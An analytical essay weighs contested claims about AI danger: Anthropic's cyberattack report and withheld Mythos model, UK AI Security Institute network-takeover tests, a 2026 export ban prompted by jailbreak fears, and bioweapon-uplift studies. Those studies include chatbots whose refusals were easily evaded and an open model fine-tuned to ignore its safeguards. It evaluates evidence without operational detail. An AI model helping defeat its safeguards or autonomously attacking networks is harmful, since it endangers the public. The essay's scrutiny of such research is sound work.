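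LeCun's theory fits the report awkwardly. In the report, Anthropic advised security teams to use AI for defence and asked developers to share information and strengthen their safeguards, but it did not ask for a law. The demand for regulation was Murphy's. The hackers had also misused Anthropic's own closed model. But Anthropic was able to notice the attack and ban the accounts because it runs Claude on its own servers, and no company could do that for a model running on the hackers' machines. A reader could easily take the story as an argument against open models, even though Anthropic had not made one.

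Security researchers also complained that Anthropic's paper included no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Companies that report an attack normally include them. A specialist who goes by djnn wrote that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable" and that the paper "smells like bullshit". Another, Kostas T, rated it "90% Flex 10% Value".

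This complaint is equally strong whatever Anthropic's motives were, and LeCun could have been right that the company wanted to scare senators even if it had published a long list of indicators. The two criticisms reached the public together, which probably made each seem to support the other.

The missing indicators are partly excusable. Anthropic said that the hackers had relied mostly on standard open-source tools, which leave less distinctive traces than custom software, and that it had notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. But it named none of the tools. The security firm Volexity had shown in October that a fuller report was possible when it published indicators for a different group, which had suspected links to China, and explained why it was confident that the group used language models. Volexity's findings make the broad outline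 of Anthropic's account more plausible, but they do not corroborate the figure of 80–90%, which rests on logs that only Anthropic can read.

The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's head of information security claimed a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan found that the model had apparently invented both the bug and its fix. A past error is a better reason for caution than a suspected motive, because it bears directly on whether the company checks what it publishes. This one justifies doubt about the percentage and the word "first". None of the critics The Stack quoted offered evidence that the campaign had not taken place.

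### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic said the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Selected organisations could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software through Project Glasswing, a programme that included up to $100 million in usage credits.

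Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, and LeCun made a similar charge. An expert quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* did not doubt some of the results but complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that it was unclear what part humans had played in finding the flaws. The security researchers had made the same complaint in November, but this time it was harder to resolve. If the model was as dangerous as Anthropic believed, withholding it was the responsible thing to do, but that also prevented most people from checking whether it was dangerous.

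Altman runs Anthropic's closest competitor, so his remark deserves as much skepticism as Anthropic's claims. OpenAI's conduct is more informative. It soon limited its own GPT-5.4-Cyber model to vetted experts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", a level in its safety rules at which a model can attack well-protected targets without human help. It seems more likely that both companies were seeing similar things in their tests than that OpenAI was copying successful marketing, because restricting a product costs money.

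The start-up AISLE disputed the substance of Anthropic's account, claiming that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. If so, Mythos was less special than it looked, and withholding it would protect people less than Anthropic supposed. But recognising a flaw after someone else has published it is much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, so the claim left open whether the small models would have found the flaws unprompted.

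People's views of the warning did not always match their attitude to Anthropic. Sacks, who attacked the blackmail study on television that same April, conceded that this warning was more on the real side. Listeners would give that concession extra weight, on Wood's account of unexpected positions, because Sacks had spent months accusing the company of scaremongering. He had not tested the model, however. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast sympathetic to AI safety, made a video about the danger days after the announcement but later reconsidered. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on the question in the title.

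### Tests by outsiders

Both men treated Mythos's ability to find vulnerabilities and its ability to exploit them as one question. Anthropic had claimed that Mythos was much better at both, and an attacker needs both skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separated the two and gathered the public evidence on each.

For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index and plotted the scores of successive models over time. The version of Mythos that Glasswing members received was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. According to Epoch, many people had thought the two models equal because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos and several benchmarks were too easy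 to show a difference between the models. Epoch's analysis was independent, but some of the scores came from the developers' own publications.

The evidence on discovery was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. Some of the rise may reflect the enormous amount of searching that Glasswing paid for, since older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems to a more advanced degree than earlier tools.

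Epoch concluded that Mythos was much better at exploiting flaws and that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain, though it seemed to raise fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. AISLE's objection therefore has some force against Anthropic's claim about discovery, but not against its claim about exploitation. Anyone who dismissed the whole announcement as marketing would have overlooked the exploitation claim, which had better evidence.

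The UK AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, ran its own tests on simulated company networks. The first, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps from initial exploration to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the test, in three of ten attempts. It got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

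The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not tell whether it could attack well-defended ones. The test network had no active defenders, the model suffered no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had given it access to the network at the start. The institute soon found that GPT-5.5 could complete the same simulation, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In a later test, the stronger version of Mythos completed runs on a second network, which the earlier version had failed to do.

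By December the institute had built a much harder network, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. The institute planted no way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. The December figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Date | Network | Model | Complete takeovers | Median time and cost |
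|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs | not given |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-6 Astra | all 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are hard to attribute to luck, since a model with a true success rate of 75% would achieve them only about 3% of the time. But the rate applies to one network under favourable conditions. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses. These limits matter more for estimating how often a criminal using the public version would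 succeed than for the claim that a current AI model can take over a hardened network without human help.

The December test cannot settle the argument about Mythos, because the institute tested only OpenAI's models. But it does support the broader warning that came with Mythos, that hacking ability was rising quickly and defenders had little time. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". Open models have also been catching up, so AISLE may have been early rather than wrong. In an earlier comparison, the institute put them four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the jump that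 Mythos had made.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview: Mythos 5 for approved cyber defenders and Fable 5 for the general public. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stricter guardrails that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either product, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching off both for everyone.

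The government cited national security. Officials feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) cites press reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the possibility of a jailbreak with officials on Thursday and that the order arrived on Friday evening. An official also said that the administration had earlier asked Anthropic to delay the release and that the company had declined.

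Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. It understood that the government had learned of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. It repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

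In April Anthropic warned that its technology was dangerous, and in June it said the danger was under control. These positions are compatible, because the warning was about a model with few safeguards and the later defence was about the safeguards. But the reassurance served Anthropic's commercial interest far more plainly than the warning had, so readers who discounted the warning because of the company's motives should have discounted the reassurance at least as much.

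In this case outsiders could supply some of the missing trust. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and said they concerned prompts for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said the problem did not appear unique to Anthropic, and nearly 150 security leaders signed his open letter against the restrictions. Anthropic had also brought in a respected researcher to assess Amazon's concerns, one who had helped set up the Defense Department's programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. Officials dismissed the researcher as a "radical Democrat". This was a crude form of discounting, because the researcher's politics had no bearing on what the jailbreak could do.

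LeCun also took Anthropic's side. In TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he compares the restriction to banning the printing press. He was not fond of the company and still thought closed models were a mistake, so his objection was more persuasive than one from an ally. It was also consistent with his position in November, when he objected to limits on who may use AI.

The standoff ended in stages. In late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the original order, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the licence requirement altogether (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to additional safeguards.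 Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score jailbreaks.

### What the company's losses say about capture

In June the government burdened Anthropic and left its rivals alone, the opposite of what the capture theory says Anthropic's warnings were meant to achieve. Uren linked this to the company's own messaging and advised it to "shut up about how dangerous its models are", because governments do not like to hear that a product will cause a "cyber apocalypse". If he is right, the warnings harmed Anthropic, which makes the company look more sincere.

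The inference is weaker than it seems, because the June order was the government's decision and is only indirect evidence of Anthropic's motives. Anthropic might have hoped that its warnings would lead to rules for the whole industry and misjudged an administration that already disliked it. A failed attempt at regulatory capture would also end in losses. The link between the warnings and the order is uncertain too, since the immediate trigger was Jassy's call about a jailbreak.

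The decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April is better evidence, because Anthropic made it and expected it to reduce sales. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks the company is equally likely to be sincere or to be pursuing regulatory capture. If a sincere company would withhold such a model 60% of the time and a scheming one 30% of the time, the decision raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to 67%. But a scheming company might expect the publicity to make up for much of the lost revenue. If it would then withhold the model 50% of the time, the probability rises only to about 55%. The June order should not change the reader's mind if it was about equally likely under either motive. A company can also be sincere about the danger and still see an advantage in rules.

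It is hard to say how much publicity Anthropic gained. Its customers for Mythos included some of the largest technology and security companies, several of which praised the model publicly, and a product too dangerous to sell is an effective advertisement for a company's other products. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August. That 38% increase came over a period that included the shutdown. Demand for its coding tools drove part of the growth, and nobody has separated out the effect of the warnings. Still, the company lost 18 days of sales of its best model and did very well, so the June losses were a smaller sacrifice than they first appeared.

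The settlement gave proponents of the capture theory something new to cite. Anthropic hoped that its work with the government and three of the largest technology companies would become the basis for "systematic rules for the whole industry", and Sacks had warned about large firms drafting the rules for everyone. But one would also expect this from a company that had just had its product shut down without a clear procedure and wanted one in place before its next release.

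Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture in August, after the investor Gavin Baker had criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn recounts that Amodei replied to Baker on X, writing that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the largest developers and favoured smaller ones, and again citing exemptions based on revenue or spending. Sacks then objected that any regulatory agency for AI would leave models waiting in long queues for approval. The exemptions still address his concern about start-ups, but they do little to address LeCun's concern about open models, because a revenue threshold does not exempt an open model from a company as large as Meta. In his post, Amodei also favoured rules that would deal with the particular dangers of open models without shutting them out. How much room such rules would leave for open models depends on how large those dangers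 are.

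## Claims that open AI models would help make biological weapons

In 2023 AI researchers argued over whether open models could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards with a short round of further training, called fine-tuning, and the developer cannot recall the model. Meta released Llama 2 this way in July 2023. That autumn, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some models likely to appear soon might be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

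They accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm. They asked developers to assess the risks before publishing weights, including what fine-tuning might add, and to consider alternatives such as releasing a model in stages. They also wanted governments to enforce such precautions when the stakes were high, for example through liability law or licensing. The paper reported no experiments on biology. Its evidence on that danger came from other people's work, including a classroom exercise that became the centre of the dispute.

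### Two demonstrations

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) course called Safeguarding the Future. Three groups of three or four people without graduate training in science asked chatbots, including GPT-4, to help them plan a pandemic. The chatbots suggested candidate viruses and explained in outline how someone might obtain them. They seldom refused, and the groups easily got around the refusals.

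Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified a pandemic agent, AI would make it accessible to many people, including some with little laboratory experience. They conceded that chatbots could not yet teach a beginner to reliably cause a pandemic, but attributed this mostly to limited public knowledge of suitable viruses. In the same paper, they proposed that outside experts test new models before release, that developers remove the most dangerous research papers from training data, and that suppliers screen all orders for synthetic DNA. In the methods section, they described the work as "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments".

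Four months later, a team that included some of the same people tested Llama 2 in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The team recruited 17 volunteers, from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology, who spent one to three hours asking two versions of the model how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. The team told them to pretend to have malicious intentions and make them obvious to the model. One version had Meta's safeguards, and the other, nicknamed "Spicy", had been fine-tuned by outside developers to ignore them.

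Volunteers were told to sound malicious because Llama 2's safeguards, though weak, would catch a request from a self-declared terrorist. The ordinary version could therefore stand in for a future model with excellent safeguards. It nearly always refused, while Spicy nearly always tried to help. No volunteer collected all the necessary information, though one came close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the means to acquire such weapons, however good the original safeguards. They proposed that developers who release weights, or fail to secure them, should be liable for any catastrophe above a set threshold and have to insure against it.

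The experiment is good evidence that safeguards on an open model are cheap to remove. Creating Spicy cost about $200, while training Llama 2 cost roughly $5 million. But the experiment compared one chatbot with another, so it couldn't show whether Spicy gave the volunteers any uplift, meaning help beyond what they could get from other resources. Testing that would have required a third condition in which people had a search engine and no chatbot.

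### Substitutes and blockers

In November 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science*, a long review of every citation on biological risk in the paper by Seger and colleagues. It begins with two conditions that an argument against open models should meet. The substitution principle requires evidence that the models provide information people could not easily find elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless if any encyclopedia explains it. The blocker principle requires evidence that a lack of this information is what stops people from making weapons. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments control uranium rather than physics textbooks.

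The blocker principle limits how much any tutor can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups have everything they need to make a weapon except perhaps the knowledge. If lack of knowledge stops only five of them, a perfect tutor raises the number of successes from 95 to 100, or about 5%. If it stops 80, the same tutor raises the number from 20 to 100, a fivefold increase. Neither demonstration measured how many groups are actually stopped by lack of knowledge.

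Neither study had a control condition, so they also didn't test whether people could have found the same information without a model. (Critics later found the same gap in some research on misbehaving models.) 1a3orn ran a few searches and thought that most of the alarming material from the classroom was easy to find online. He also imagined a world in which Google had arrived only in 2020, and rewrote a passage from Gopal and colleagues as a warning about search engines. The warning was just as convincing, though few people would have banned Google because of it.

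The missing control mattered more because others cited the exercise widely. Seger and colleagues cited it twice. They also cited a statement from a biosecurity meeting and an essay by the researcher Jonas Sandbrink, both of which cited the exercise, though Sandbrink himself called it an open question whether chatbots taught dangerous topics better than search engines did. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited the exercise to support a statement that systems like ChatGPT could already give step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens. A reader who counted footnotes would have counted the same uncontrolled experiment several times.

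Much of the remaining evidence came from Anthropic, which had spent more than 150 hours testing its models with biosecurity experts. The company judged the added danger "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", but did not publish the data. 1a3orn considered this some evidence, but too little to base a law on.

The review's most damaging charge concerned funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with the effective altruism movement. The foundation had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, the non-profit where several of the experimenters worked, at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Seger worked, and at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety. Sandbrink and the organisers of the biosecurity meeting had received smaller grants. 1a3orn suggested that the foundation had either paid for honest research that happened to lack a control group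 or paid for research to cite in support of a ban it already wanted. He allowed that the truth could lie between the two.

### The replies

A member of the Llama team who worked at SecureBio conceded in the comments that including a group with only a search engine would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed including one beforehand and decided against it, but the reply did not explain why. Without that group, the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the danger from non-experts.

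The same researcher defended the claim about future models, arguing that a chatbot is useful as a cheap expert that can explain a protocol or suggest how to check whether an experiment has worked, even if every fact it mentions is in a library. The researcher added that anyone who expects AI to speed up drug research should explain why it would not speed up weapons research too. 1a3orn replied that this argument also applies to closed models, which would answer the same innocent-sounding questions. He also thought compulsory catastrophe insurance would amount to a ban, because hardly anyone who gives software away could afford it.

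The team acknowledged in its reply that it could have made much the same case without volunteers, by reporting that experts had found the model able to guide them. It ran the event partly because the point about non-experts is often unclear to policymakers and other general readers. Anthropic's employee gave a similar reason for the blackmail experiment. The wish to persuade may have affected the event's design, because a comparison group using a search engine would not have made the danger more vivid and might have made it look smaller.

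Other commenters defended the policy paper. 1a3orn had introduced it as an argument for banning powerful open models, but a footnote to its first recommendation reads: "Note that we do not claim that existing models are already too risky." The footnote also disclaims any prediction about the next generation. 1a3orn accepted that he should have paid more attention to the distinction, but pointed out that the paper made factual claims about models at an unspecified future date while recommending policies to begin now or soon. One of Seger's co-authors agreed with the criticism of the cited biology and of how strongly the paper had put its case.

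### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Another SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded his work, said the critique had overlooked that people who study biological risk often base their views partly on evidence they think would be dangerous to share, such as a realistic route to a weapon. He acknowledged that they could misread this evidence, and that outsiders could not correct the mistake while it stayed secret.

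Gopal and colleagues had withheld their detailed chat logs and hidden the key steps in their main figure, though readers with legitimate reasons could apply to see more of the logs. These precautions seem sensible, but they left readers unable to check how the team had decided that a volunteer came close. Gopal and colleagues had also trained Spicy on virology papers, and critics complained that the team was blaming the model for information that came from the papers. A revised version of the paper stated that this training had not appreciably improved the model but, as 1a3orn noted, described no experiment that would show this, so readers could not check that claim either.

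1a3orn argued that an organisation that has secret evidence and wants new laws must be above reproach in everything it does show. He suggested that such organisations recruit trusted opponents as collaborators and pay them for their time.

But secrecy does not excuse the missing control. A team can withhold every question and answer and still publish how well people did with and without a chatbot, since a difference in average scores contains nothing a terrorist could use.

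### The controlled studies of January 2024

Two organisations published comparisons of this kind nearly three months after the critique appeared. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) assembled 15 teams to play malicious groups. Four teams had only the internet, and 11 also had one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan of attack, with up to 80 hours per member.

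Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which gives a low result if either score is low. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 would get 3, compared with 5 under an ordinary average. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without AI. However, the comparison group had only four teams, so the study was likely to detect only a large difference. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a model.

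OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a test with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Within each half, OpenAI randomly gave some participants the internet alone and the others GPT-4 as well. Graders who did not know who had used the model scored written answers to five tasks. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the sample was large enough to detect only very large effects. OpenAI gave only the experts a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests, which may explain their larger gain.

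OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift". Its account gave some support to both of 1a3orn's principles, because participants found dangerous information online more easily than the company expected, and OpenAI stressed that information alone is not enough to make a weapon.

These studies justified 1a3orn's demand for a control group. They did not show that AI was harmless, although RAND came close to saying so in its publicity. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by non-state groups. He suggests that this may overstate the results, since the study tested only whether people could write a plan. RAND also presented a failure to detect a difference as a finding that there was none. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in their own summary, where they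 advised readers to keep watching because models were changing quickly.

### Written tests and laboratory work

By 2025 the companies were more worried. In June OpenAI executives told Axios that they expected forthcoming models to reach the "high" level of risk in the company's safety rules (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was unacceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack occurred before deciding on safeguards. Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, partly because it found in its own trials that the model helped novices plan how to acquire a weapon. Until then, uplift trials had often involved only eight to ten people.

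*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, run by a team mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers. The team gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Some had only the internet, and others also had leading models from mid-2025. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so for written problems the internet was no longer a good substitute for a chatbot. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets of problems that allowed the comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

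The blocker principle required a different kind of test. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which worked with OpenAI on such evaluations, had noted that earlier experiments measured performance on written tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work on five tasks in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, using safe stand-in materials and without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with the usual safety filters switched off. The people judging the results did not know who was in which group.

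The preregistered main measure was the share of participants who completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five people without AI (6.6%). The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

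The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it produced. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. With so few successes, they estimated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A reader who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, and who learned only that the result was not significant, should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If the reader had instead thought a tripling and no effect equally likely, the probability of a tripling should fall from 50% to about 22%.

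After seeing the data, the researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. AI probably gave a modest benefit, much smaller than on written problems. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it does not show how much AI would help someone who also had to do those steps.

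Given these results, 1a3orn's two principles now lead to different conclusions. By mid-2025 AI gave novices far better answers than they could find for themselves, but a lack of answers does not seem to have been their main obstacle in the laboratory. Models have improved a great deal since then, and people may have become better at using them, so the laboratory result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues themselves warned against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

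Neither trial compared open models with closed ones. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, which suggests that keeping the weights private gave little protection in mid-2025. However, a company can later strengthen the safeguards on a closed model, but not on weights that people have already downloaded. If open models trail closed ones in biology by only a few months, as they do in hacking, anyone can now download a model about as capable as those in the two trials.

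### A forecast heard as a report

In their policy paper, Seger and colleagues wrote about models that did not yet exist. Gopal and colleagues also wrote mostly about future models, and thought that current ones had "arguably" not crossed the threshold of danger. Many readers nevertheless took both groups to be saying that Llama 2 could help a terrorist, and much of the 2023 dispute was about that claim. One commenter complained that supporters of open models kept attacking this position although nobody serious held it. Another replied that a member of the Llama team had just said that releasing Llama 2 had already harmed everyone on Earth.

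The demonstrations were easy to misread as claims about current models, because researchers can test only models that exist, and an account of volunteers questioning a real chatbot is more memorable than a sentence about its successors. The Center for AI Safety's statement was in the present tense from the start.

Confusing the two claims damaged the credibility of the people giving the warning. The claim about current models was easier to attack, and once a SecureBio researcher had conceded that the evidence did not support it, the forecast looked discredited too. Readers could then mistake the null results of January 2024 for a refutation of the forecast, which was about models that nobody had yet built. A reader who stopped following the subject at that point would have been badly prepared for the written tests of 2026. The evidence for this damage comes mostly from forum threads, so its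 extent is hard to judge. 1a3orn, at least, also distrusted the policy paper's citations on other subjects, which he had not checked but expected to be just as poor.

The forecasters were partly responsible, because a forecast with no date is almost impossible to test. Gopal and colleagues wrote only that "[f]uture models will" cross the threshold. Dario Amodei was more specific, telling Congress in 2023 that within two to three years AI might be able to fill in all the missing steps in making a biological weapon. The written tests support the direction of his forecast, but the laboratory trial gives no sign that models had got that far by the summer of 2025.

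### Whether the funder explains the conclusions

1a3orn accused Open Philanthropy of paying for studies that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts were. This is an almost accurate description of the two demonstrations. The classroom exercise would have had the same result even if chatbots had been no better than a search engine. But that is a flaw in the design, and it would be just as serious if a foundation with no opinion on AI had paid for the work.

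The charge is weaker as an explanation of why the researchers reached their conclusions. One commenter, who worked for another organisation that Open Philanthropy funded, said the foundation had almost never asked for work on a particular subject. The foundation had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, whose researcher wrote the paper that 1a3orn cited as evidence that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a weapon. RAND's null result appeared on the effective altruism movement's own forum, in a post titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. The person who posted it had helped to spread the earlier claims and thought it important to publicise the negative finding as well.

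The laboratory trial is a better test of whether the researchers could only find danger. Hong and colleagues thank several SecureBio staff for help with its design and operations. They also thank Anjali Gopal, the first author of the Llama paper, who had since moved to Anthropic. Lennart Justen, another of that paper's authors, sat on the committee that decided which participants had attended enough to count in a secondary analysis. People who had warned of the danger in 2023 thus helped run an experiment that could have contradicted them, and its main result did not support them. However, Open Philanthropy is not among the trial's named funders, so the trial is better evidence about the researchers than about the influence of the foundation's money.

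A funder can influence a field without asking for any particular result. A foundation worried about biological weapons will tend to support people who share that worry, and they may see no need for a control group when the danger already seems obvious. This would explain the flaw in the 2023 papers. It is also a reason to treat agreement among five organisations with the same funder as weaker evidence than agreement among five unconnected ones.

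The trial's funders also had interests. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, whose members might welcome evidence that their products were safe or that their open competitors' products were not. The forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. But Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure before the work began, and they labelled the more alarming pooled estimate as an analysis devised afterwards. A reader who distrusts the forum can ignore that estimate and still use the main result.

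## Biosafety warnings: altered bird flu, synthetic horsepox and mirror life

Biologists were arguing about the motives behind alarming results long before people began asking chatbots about viruses. Their disputes over bird flu, horsepox and mirror life are worth comparing because the people who raised the alarm had very different stakes. The virologists who altered bird flu in 2011 wanted to continue such experiments. The team that rebuilt horsepox had funding from a company developing a vaccine. Several of the scientists who warned against mirror life in 2024 had once hoped to create it.

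### Bird flu in ferrets

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. Virologists generally regard ferrets as the best animal model of human flu, as Doherty and Thomas (2012) explain in *Dangerous for ferrets*. The experiment drew much attention at the conference. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a similar result with a different altered virus. Both said their findings would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines.

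The result was therefore both a warning about nature and an argument for funding more work like theirs. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both studies through the same grant, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. It reversed its position in March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing from the researchers, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained to the NIH that the agenda and the choice of speakers had favoured publication.

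Fouchier first described his virus as probably among the most dangerous that anyone could make. But his paper, published in June 2012, reported that none of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had died. Critics had taken the earlier description seriously. *A Plea for Caution*, a 2012 essay, assumes that the altered virus remained highly virulent in ferrets and warns that an escape could kill millions of people.

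The same essay argues more convincingly that the risk was real because the experiment was meant to imitate adaptation to humans, even though nobody knew whether the virus would spread among people. Fouchier could not easily reply that ferrets are a poor guide to people, because his findings would then be a poor guide for surveillance too. His critics had a similar problem if they called the findings useless but the virus a proven threat. Doubts about ferrets lower both the expected benefit and the expected danger, so they do little to settle whether the experiment was worth doing.

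Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work in January 2012 and resumed a year later. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* recounts that the HIV researcher Simon Wain-Hobson objected that the flu researchers had ended the pause themselves, without input from governments and international organisations. Twenty-two virologists announced later in 2013 that they wanted to do similar experiments on another bird flu, H7N9. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) note in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that the virologists gave much the same reasons as before. In 2014 the White House stopped funding for such research on influenza and two coronaviruses while officials reviewed the risks.

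### Two estimates of the same danger

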